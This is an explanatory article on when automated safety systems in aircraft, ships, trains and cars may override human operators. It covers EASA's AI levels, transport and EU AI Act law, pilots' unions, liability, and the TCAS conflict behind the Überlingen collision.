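# When a safety system may override human instructions in aviation and transport

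## What an override is and who holds authority

Many aircraft, trains, ships and cars have systems that can override the person at the controls. A train can brake automatically after its driver passes a red signal, a car can brake for a pedestrian the driver has not seen, and some airliners prevent pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall the wing. Designers add these systems because people at the controls make fatal mistakes. The systems can also cause fatal accidents, so designers must decide in advance, for each kind of conflict, whether the person or the machine has final authority.

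An airliner's wing lifts well only while it meets the air at a moderate angle. Past a critical angle, the airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A pilot flying low and slow toward rising ground might pull the stick fully back and keep it there. If the aircraft has a flight computer between the stick and the control surfaces, the computer can raise the nose to an angle just short of the stall and hold it there however hard the pilot pulls, overriding the instruction to raise it further.

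This is an override, an action by a system that blocks, changes or replaces a person's instruction. When a person does the same to a system, for instance by pressing a disconnect button, the person cancels it. Authority is the ability to decide and act without the other party's approval. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines it in nearly the same words in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Final authority is the narrower right to have one's decision prevail when person and system disagree. In the example, the pilot has authority over almost everything, but the designers have given the computer final authority over the angle of the wing to the air. They did so even though aviation law commonly gives the captain final authority over the flight.

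The stall limit in the example is a hard limit, which a person cannot exceed while the system works normally. If the sensors fail, the computer may drop the protection, and the same pull on the stick will then stall the aircraft. A person can exceed a soft limit by pushing harder or confirming the command.

### Four strengths of intervention

When a person's instruction appears dangerous, a safety system can respond in four ways, from weakest to strongest. It can warn the person with a horn, a light or a shaking control column, but let the instruction through unchanged. It can impose a soft limit by resisting the instruction, for example by stiffening a pedal under the driver's foot. It can impose a hard limit, so that commands beyond it have no effect. Or it can brake or climb without the person commanding it.

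A warning does not override anyone. Resistance is a borderline case because it changes the outcome only if the person gives way. Blocking an instruction and acting without one are both full overrides. How forcefully a system intervenes and whether the person can cancel the intervention are separate design decisions, so acting unasked is not always more final than blocking. An emergency brake may release as soon as the driver presses the accelerator firmly, while a hard limit gives the pilot no way to cancel it.

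A general design principle is to use the weakest intervention that will do the job. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, include "minimum viable technology assertiveness" and "defer to people" among fourteen rules of thumb for designers. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of comment from practitioners. Those comments are evidence that designers find the rules usable, but they can't show whether following the rules reduces deaths.

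An override system of any strength can fail in two ways. A wrong activation occurs when the system acts unnecessarily, such as when a car brakes hard for a sign above the road. A missed activation occurs when the system fails to act when needed. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research and accident analyses, gives a clear example of a missed activation. Logic in the DC-9 airliner's wind-shear warning system suppressed the warning for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. On 2 July 1994, a DC-9 met severe wind shear at 275 feet near Charlotte airport while its flaps were moving, and crashed.

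A wrong activation can do more harm when the intervention is stronger. A false warning distracts the crew, and repeated false warnings make them less likely to believe the alarm. Gawron cites Edwards's 1976 distinction between an alarm's engineering reliability and its credibility to the crew. A system that wrongly blocks a command can prevent the only manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft.

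### Whose instruction the system overrides

The person at the controls usually holds authority. Pilots, train drivers, ships' officers and car drivers have training or at least a licence, can see some things the machine cannot, and are normally responsible for the result.

A passenger in a driverless taxi may tell it to stop on a motorway, and a passenger on a train may pull the emergency handle in a tunnel. Passengers have the most to lose, but they usually know little about the system, and nobody has appointed them to command it. Air traffic controllers, police officers directing traffic, and remote operators supervising vehicles from a control room give instructions from outside the vehicle. They may have a wider view than anyone on board, but that view can be seconds old, and a vehicle may have trouble confirming who sent the instruction.

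These instructions can conflict with one another as well as with the system. For example, a controller may tell a crew to climb while their collision-avoidance equipment signals a descent. The crew may overrule the controller by following the equipment, or the aircraft may descend automatically and overrule both. EASA asks applicants to list every end user who will interact with a system, along with their role, responsibilities and expected expertise. Anyone assessing overrides needs a longer list, because a passenger or a police officer may give an instruction without being an intended user.

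### The four functions and EASA's scale

Calling a system "automated" is too vague to establish who holds authority. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions, modelled on the stages by which people process information. EASA summarises these as information acquisition (sensing and registering data), information analysis (working out what the data imply), decision-making (choosing among alternatives) and action implementation (carrying out the choice). Designers can automate each function to a low or high degree. For decisions, the range runs from a computer that offers no help, through one that acts unless the person vetoes it in time, to one that acts regardless of what the person does.

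The scheme distinguishes a stall warning from stall protection, which is an override. Both need a sensor that measures the wing's angle of attack and a computer that compares it with the critical value. A stall warning leaves the decision and the action to the pilot, while stall protection chooses a smaller angle than the pilot asked for and moves the control surfaces to match.

EASA built its own scale on these four functions and added the question of who may intervene. It describes four relations between a system and its end user:

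- **Directed:** the end user can monitor the system actively, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions in relative independence, while both keep a shared picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the operation and can overrule selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
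- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can overrule the system.

| EASA level | What the system contributes | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support in acquiring and analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Support in making decisions | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
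| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

The person's ability to intervene is more limited at Level 3A than at Level 2B. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot and renegotiates them in ordinary language. The pilot can still step into any decision or action. Its example of 3A is an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The drone operator's authority therefore depends on the alert. If the system does not detect that it is in trouble, the operator can still intervene but receives no prompt to do so.

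People often describe these levels more loosely by saying that a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect until they decide, which fits Level 1 and those Level 2A systems that only carry out the user's choice. A person is on the loop when the system acts while they watch and can stop it, which fits Level 2B and, to a lesser extent, 3A. These terms don't match the levels exactly. EASA places an automatic landing that proceeds unless the pilot decides to go around at Level 2A, though that pilot is on the loop in the ordinary sense. It also describes an end user at Level 3A as "in the loop of operations". It is more useful for an assessor to ask which actions the person can stop, how they will know to stop them, and how long that takes. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, similarly warns that placing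 a human in the loop "is not enough" without training, alerting and a workable means of override and recovery.

In that warning, "override" means something a person does to a machine, which we called cancelling above. EASA's scale describes people supervising machines. It has no level for stall protection, where the pilot flies and the computer monitors the pilot's commands, intervening only when one crosses the limit. EASA also applies the scale only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, and tells applicants to classify a system by its high-level task rather than by its smaller functions, so a conventional stall limit has no EASA level. Applying the scale's wording to it anyway would produce the odd result of a pilot with full authority over the aircraft and none over one variable. The level is also fixed at its highest value for the life of the design, while a protection can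 come and go within a single flight. The scale is therefore a good guide to how much a person has handed over to a machine in general, but it doesn't describe any particular override well.

The classification is also still changing. The 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 below the others, for systems that process information with no user interaction and no link to a decision. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human end user may be remote or absent, according to the agency's announcement (EASA, 2026). None of this is binding yet, but EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says they classify systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion.

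### Must the human be in command?

Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, gave the best-known answer to the question of who should hold authority. In *Aviation Automation* (1997) he began from the premise that people bear responsibility for the outcome and concluded that they must be in command. That requires them to be involved and informed, and the machine to behave predictably. One reason for giving people command is that it is unfair to blame a captain for an outcome the captain had no power to change. The other is that designers write protections for the situations they have thought of, and the person at the controls may be facing one they missed.

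An accident at Nagoya, Japan, shows what the principle guards against. In Gawron's account, the pilots of an Airbus accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft trims itself to climb. They thought they had disengaged it and pushed the nose down to continue the approach, but the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled and crashed. The automation was still following the crew's earlier instruction, and they did not know that it conflicted with their latest one.

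The objection to Billings is that his position depends on a person who is prompt, correct, conscious and well-meaning. People can be too slow. A NASA and industry workshop reported in 1981 that automation makes possible some tasks that human crews cannot do, and gave close-range collision avoidance as an example. People can also be mistaken. At Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the two settings looked much alike on the displays. The aircraft followed that setting until it crashed. People can also lose consciousness, and a few have intended to destroy the aircraft.

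These failures do not all count equally against Billings. A pilot who pulls back hard on the stick wants to live, and a computer that prevents the stall makes that more likely than the pull does. A system that lands the aircraft when the crew is unconscious takes command from nobody. An override defeats what the pilot actually wants, and directly contradicts Billings, only when the pilot is hostile. But the control inputs may not reveal which case it is, because a hard pull on the stick looks much the same whether the pilot is panicking or has just seen a mast ahead.

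Leaving a person formally in command does not guarantee that they will command competently. An industry working group found in 2013 that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Gawron describes the worst case, in which a failure returns control without notice to an operator who has come to depend on the system. The operator must then detect the failure, understand the situation and recover, perhaps within seconds. Billings's principle still holds as a default, but a designer who departs from it should be able to name the condition in which the person cannot be relied on and show that the system can recognise that condition.

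### Rule-based and learned systems

Most overrides in service are rule-based. An engineer specifies a condition and a response, and the software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs. In an aircraft with a stall limit, for example, the elevator stops following the stick when the wing's angle to the airflow reaches a set value. The equipment that stops a train at a red signal is also rule-based. Camera-based emergency braking in cars is the common mixed case, in which a learned component recognises the pedestrian and a written rule typically decides when to brake.

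Fixed rules make a system traceable, but not necessarily correct or easy to understand. At Charlotte, a rule working as written suppressed the warning. Vakil and Hansman (2000), as summarised by Gawron, counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing airliners and found that the transitions between modes were extremely complex. Their survey of 93 pilots identified the same transitions as troublesome.

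*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves with exposure to data. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, so an engineer can no longer trace a decision to a line of code and the requirement behind it. EASA notes that requirements alone may not fully describe this behaviour, and that it can change with the operating context, the quality of the data or an update to the model. Approval therefore has to rely more on evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use and that the model performs well on cases absent from those data.

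Learned components also change how engineers assess failure. In conventional aircraft safety assessment, engineers treat only hardware as liable to random failure. They put no reliability figure on software and rely on disciplined development to keep errors out. For a learned component, EASA wants performance measures from which an assessor can estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. Someone therefore has to measure the rates of wrong and missed activations, and those rates will be uncertain. More data can reduce the uncertainty that comes from gaps in training, but some sensor noise will remain.

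Those rates hold only inside the operating domain, the conditions for which developers designed the system and in which they have shown that it works. EASA therefore expects monitoring that detects inputs from outside the domain, and functions that keep the operation safe when such inputs occur. Detecting such inputs can be fairly simple with a handful of sensor readings, but it is much harder with camera images because nobody can list the permitted images the way an engineer lists permitted airspeeds.

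The agency grades aircraft software and hardware items by criticality, with A the most critical. In its March 2024 guidance, it said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only in items below grades A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only in grade D items. The model must also be frozen at approval, so it cannot keep learning in service. A learned component that could by itself force an airliner's nose down near the ground would almost certainly fall within the excluded grades.

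## Checking what the law allows

A designer whose system can override a captain or driver has to satisfy two kinds of law. Design rules, such as EASA's limits on learned components, determine what equipment an authority will approve. Operating rules determine who commands the vehicle and who is responsible for what it does. The best-known statements of human authority in transport are operating rules. Their drafters were mainly trying to settle disputes between people, so the rules permit more overrides than their wording suggests.

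### Aircraft captains and ship masters

In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then ask for a written report. The international rules of the air, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". They also let the pilot depart from the rules when safety makes that absolutely necessary.

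Both texts establish who prevails when a captain disagrees with a first officer or an airline manager, but neither requires a manufacturer to build an aircraft that does everything the captain commands. The FAA approved the hard limits on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners through special conditions, which are requirements it writes when a design has a feature that the ordinary airworthiness rules do not cover. In practice, the captain has final authority over the aircraft as certified, with those limits in place.

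The design rules are stricter about autopilots. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, each pilot of a large airliner must have a control that quickly disengages the autopilot and the automatic thrust. The FAA would therefore reject an autopilot that pilots could not disconnect, even though it has accepted stall limits that have no disconnect control. An applicant needs to find the rule that covers the particular function and can't rely on what the FAA accepted for another.

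At sea, the main text is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Regulation 34-1 of its chapter V forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" to prevent or restrict any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. This comes closer to forbidding an override than the aviation texts do, because it prohibits interference as well as saying who is in charge. A steering computer is not a person and cannot breach the regulation, but a company that installed one the master could not cancel might have restricted the master. That is an argument from the wording, and the state whose flag the ship flies may read it differently. Regulation 24 of the same chapter requires that when a ship uses automatic steering in dense traffic, poor visibility or another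 hazardous situation, the crew must be able to take manual control immediately.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been writing a separate code for autonomous ships. Its negotiators agreed early on that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one from 1 January 2032. A shipbuilder should ask the flag state which text it now applies, because a voluntary code does not replace SOLAS.

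### Drivers

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic binds most European countries, but not the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. A strict reading would rule out any braking or steering system that the driver could not cancel. The parties therefore added paragraph 5bis, which took effect in March 2016. Under this paragraph, a system counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

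A carmaker can lawfully build an intervention that the driver cannot cancel if an international regulation covers the system and permits this. If no such regulation covers a new system, the driver must be able to override it or switch it off.

Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, goes further and addresses the requirement to have a driver at all. A vehicle satisfies that requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on its operation. This applies only within the country whose domestic rules are in force. A car that may lawfully drive itself in one country may need an attentive driver after it crosses the border, so its designers have to decide how it will detect the crossing and what it will do then.

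WP.29, a United Nations forum, sets the international technical regulations. One of them, UN Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping and lets the driver take over by steering, although the system may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. WP.29 set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety. Since it also covers vehicles with no driver's seat, it cannot require a driver override in every case. Manufacturers should check the final wording on user takeover and each country's start date with the authority that will approve the vehicle.

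Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. Some authorised vehicles will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could drive but is not driving. The vehicle may issue a transition demand, which asks that person to take control within a set period. The Act leaves detailed requirements, including those for handing over control, to regulations and to the terms of each authorisation. The government aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

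### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most explicit general rule on human control of machines. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must fit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

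- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- intervene or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item suits a factory robot better than an airliner, which cannot halt safely until it has landed. For an aircraft, stopping the system would have to mean disconnecting it and handing control to a pilot or a simpler system that can continue the flight.

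Article 14 also doesn't cover most of the overrides now in service. The recitals exclude software that only executes rules defined by people, as conventional stall limits and train-stop systems do. The article would matter for a learned component that decides when to take control. Even then, the words "appropriate and proportionate" mean that it doesn't require a human veto over every action.

The AI Act lists civil aviation, motor vehicles, railways and marine equipment separately, as sectors that already have their own approval systems, and Article 14 does not apply directly to their products. Instead, the Act amended each sector's law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. Article 108 makes this amendment for aviation. The legislators wanted to avoid two approval processes for one aircraft, in which an AI authority and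 an aviation authority might disagree about the same function.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this arrangement and extended it. It adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). When the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components under those articles, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". The Commission must therefore consider Article 14, but it can adapt the article to flight.

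The same amendment delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Both dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. Aircraft and car manufacturers become subject to human-oversight duties when their sector's own rules impose them, and those rules have separate timetables, so 2 August 2028 is not the date Article 14 begins to bind an aircraft programme. The Act does apply directly to suppliers of road-traffic management software, because safety components for managing road traffic count as critical infrastructure.

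### EASA's unfinished rules

The aviation-specific rules on AI are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would insert the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September the first proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses and the second had not yet been published.

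The notice keeps the agency's ban on systems that keep learning in service. EASA told Halldale that developers must train systems offline and release updates through a controlled process. The agency also wants operators to understand a system's limitations well enough to intervene safely. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. These dates are his account of the agency's expectations, so an applicant would need to confirm them with EASA.

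Level 3 appears only in the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two arrangements that the draft proposes at this level in place of a person who can intervene at any moment. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring and emulates an attentive human.

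According to the essay, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight plausibly can, if the alert comes early enough for a person to act on it. Delegated oversight, in which one machine supervises another, is harder to reconcile with the article because the text refers to oversight by natural persons. EASA has some freedom because aviation rules need only take the article into account. It may argue that people exercise the oversight beforehand, by specifying and testing the supervising system. The final rules will have to settle whether that legally counts as human oversight, and until they do, an applicant should not base a product on the draft's answer.

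### The pilots' unions and the off switch

The pilots' unions want a much simpler rule. *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*, published in November 2025 by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), covers any system that can move the flight controls or change the thrust. IFALPA asks that pilots have "full and sole authority" to select the level of automation and be able to take full control whenever they wish. If a system reconfigures itself, pilots should be able to undo the change immediately if it is wrong or if they judge that safety requires it. They should also be able to disengage any malfunctioning system completely with a simple, intuitive action.

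IFALPA adds that taking over should require no exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Certification rules already use a similar phrase for an aircraft's handling, so a manufacturer would find it hard to object. A cut-off switch is of little use if the pilot then needs both arms to hold the aircraft level while also finding the right page of a checklist.

The demands differ in how much they would forbid. A right to disengage a malfunctioning system is compatible with a hard limit, provided the crew can recognise the malfunction. A right to take full control "when desired" would turn every hard limit into a soft one, because pilots could switch off stall protection while it was working perfectly. In its abstract, IFALPA makes the stronger demand, that pilots be able to "override or disengage them instantly". The federation presents no accident data to show that this would save more aircraft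 than it would lose.

The unions' position dates back to at least 1982, when *Automation of the Flight Path* (Oliver, Hoagland and Terhune) stated that the US pilots' union would accept automation of flight-critical systems only if the pilot had enough information to evaluate what the automation was doing and could assume manual control. The paper gave automatic landing as an example of automation without adequate information. Airlines now routinely use automatic landing in fog, so objections of this kind have not permanently kept a function out of the cockpit.

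The unions have hardened their position in response to AI. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, told Halldale that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that might appear to grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. African Pilot (2026) reported a joint ECA and IFALPA paper in January that accepts AI in aviation only as a support tool. EASA's framework already departs from this position at Level 2B, where the system holds part of the authority, and goes further at Level 3.

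IFALPA and EASA also disagree about what justifies a new system. IFALPA wants manufacturers to install new flight-path systems only to solve proven safety problems. EASA expects its proposed rules to "maintain the current level of safety" while benefiting innovation and efficiency. A new system that saved fuel without changing safety could pass EASA's test but would fail IFALPA's.

Manufacturers differ on how much control they leave to pilots. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* reports that the crew can at any time override and disconnect an experimental system that taxis an aircraft on the ground. Kairós Aeroespacial, which has developed an AI aid for cockpit decisions, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The unions could accept both products, but neither has to deal with a pilot whose command is itself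 the danger. Airbus has sold airliners with hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988, and the authorities certified them. An applicant is therefore free to propose a limit that pilots cannot cancel. Until EASA finishes its rules, a rule-based limit will be much easier to justify than a learned one.

### Who answers when nobody could stop it

Operating rules make the captain or driver responsible because that person has control. An override that the person cannot cancel removes some of that control but may leave them just as responsible. EASA has not resolved this for its highest levels of automation. Its September 2026 conference paper only suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation". The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), a commentary on air taxis by Eding Yi of the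 University of Hong Kong, argues that regulators must not only certify such machines but also define the authority under which the machines act and who is responsible when they cause harm.

Until someone does, general liability law applies, and it treats punishment and compensation differently. Punishing a pilot usually requires some fault on the pilot's part. A pilot who gave the right command but was overridden by a computer has a strong defence, even if the operating rule makes the pilot directly responsible. The defence is weaker if the pilot engaged the system outside its approved conditions or ignored a procedure for disconnecting it.

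On international flights covered by the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must compensate passengers for death or injury in an accident, up to a fixed limit, without proof of negligence. Above that limit, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone was. After paying compensation, the airline may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

In March 2019, a rule-based function on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The crew switched off the electric trim that the function used, but could not bring the nose back up with the manual wheel. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In November 2021, in a Chicago federal court, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the victims' families. This was an agreement between the parties, so it sets no precedent, but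 it suggests that a manufacturer will struggle to avoid liability by pointing to an off switch if the crew could not recover after using it.

European product law is becoming more favourable to claimants. A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court may presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely. A system can be defective even if it did exactly what its engineers specified, because the test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect.

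British road law allocates responsibility most clearly. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then pursue the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and makes an authorised company answerable to the regulator instead. The immunity ends if the person takes control, or fails to do so by the end of a valid transition demand. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits an offence, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The driver of an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking has none of these protections, remains responsible for the driving and, if the car brakes for no reason and causes a crash, has to show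 that the system was the cause.

Checking whether an override was lawful takes recorded data. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the automated system switches on, when the driver cancels it and when it signals the driver to take over. To check a hard limit in an aircraft, investigators would need the pilot's command, the value of the limit at that moment and the resulting movement of the control surface, all timestamped by the same clock.

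## Deciding whose instruction comes first

The law usually determines who commands a vehicle, but the commander can still receive two incompatible instructions with only seconds to choose between them, too little time to work out which source has better information. Someone has to rank the sources beforehand, and everyone involved has to use the same ranking. The aviation industry learned this from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a rule-based system that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close.

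### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS queries the transponders around it, calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in its reply, and updates the predicted time until closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain, alerting the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, if the predicted vertical gap is still too small, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". ACAS X, a newer family of systems, uses a different method to time its advisories.

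If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers must not choose the same vertical direction. Each selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, preferably without the flight paths crossing. The first to choose sends the other a message that rules out the same choice. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The pilots and the air traffic controller take no part in this exchange.

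TCAS is designed for pilots who react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that starts level and responds this way will move about 700 feet in the 35 seconds available, so two moving in opposite directions will gain about 1,400 feet of separation. But if one crew obeys TCAS while the other does the reverse on a controller's instruction, both go the same way and may gain no separation. Manoeuvring against an advisory can therefore be worse than ignoring it, because if the second crew had stayed level, the first would still have gained its 700 feet.

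Conflicting instructions from a controller and the collision-avoidance system TCAS nearly caused a disaster in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend, but used the flight number of a Boeing 747. Both aircraft belonged to Japan Airlines. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had told him to, and the DC-10's crew descended too. The 747's captain saw the other aircraft in time and dived beneath it. They passed about 135 metres apart, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO tell pilots explicitly to follow the TCAS advisory, but they published their report in July 2002, after 71 people had died in an accident involving the same conflict.

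### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany at night, under Zurich air traffic control. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS memory to reconstruct the last minute before the planes collided (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

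| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; the co-pilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly because of crossing traffic; the instructor in command orders the descent before the message ends | Level |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down just as TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain disconnects the autopilot within about two seconds |
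| 33 | The co-pilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb; the instructor replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | Starting to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the co-pilot repeats it, but the descent continues | Descending, less than 100 feet from the Tupolev's altitude |
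| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working two desks alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another flight. He had also told the crew to look for the traffic to their right, but it was to their left.

TCAS had directed the Boeing to descend because it was the lower aircraft, by 50 feet or less. The controller could not have known that, and the Tupolev's instructor may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. The instructor had heard the controller urgently refer to the conflicting traffic twice. The BFU found his decision understandable from his point of view.

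He also had no clear rule to follow. ICAO's procedures told pilots to use advisories, but left them their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual described obeying controllers as the most important way to avoid collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities put the advisory first, but was not legally binding on either operator. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised advisories in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a controller giving a contrary instruction.

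The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they should follow the advisory because they have no better basis for a decision at that moment. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height from lights on a dark night.

Version 7 of TCAS, then in use, could reverse an advisory only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended almost together, so TCAS never reversed its advisories. Engineers proposed a change in 2004 after this weakness was observed in Europe, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes its part in testing the change. According to the FAA, Version 7.1 improves the reversal logic for such "vertical chase" encounters. Designers of any system that coordinates with another vehicle should plan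 for the other operator disobeying instructions.

### The advisory outranks the controller

ICAO rewrote its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, gives terrain and stalls as examples of such dangers. Pilots must therefore put avoiding the ground and staying in controlled flight first, the advisory second and the controller's instruction third.

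Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller in turn must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. That rule already existed in 2002, but it depended on a radio call from the pilot. The Boeing's crew could not make that call until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the controller was using the frequency to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend.

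Aircraft can now transmit their collision-avoidance advisories automatically to ground radar. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used these messages to check whether pilots obey. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. A summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski), classed only 38% as followed. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction to the advisory in 34% of cases.

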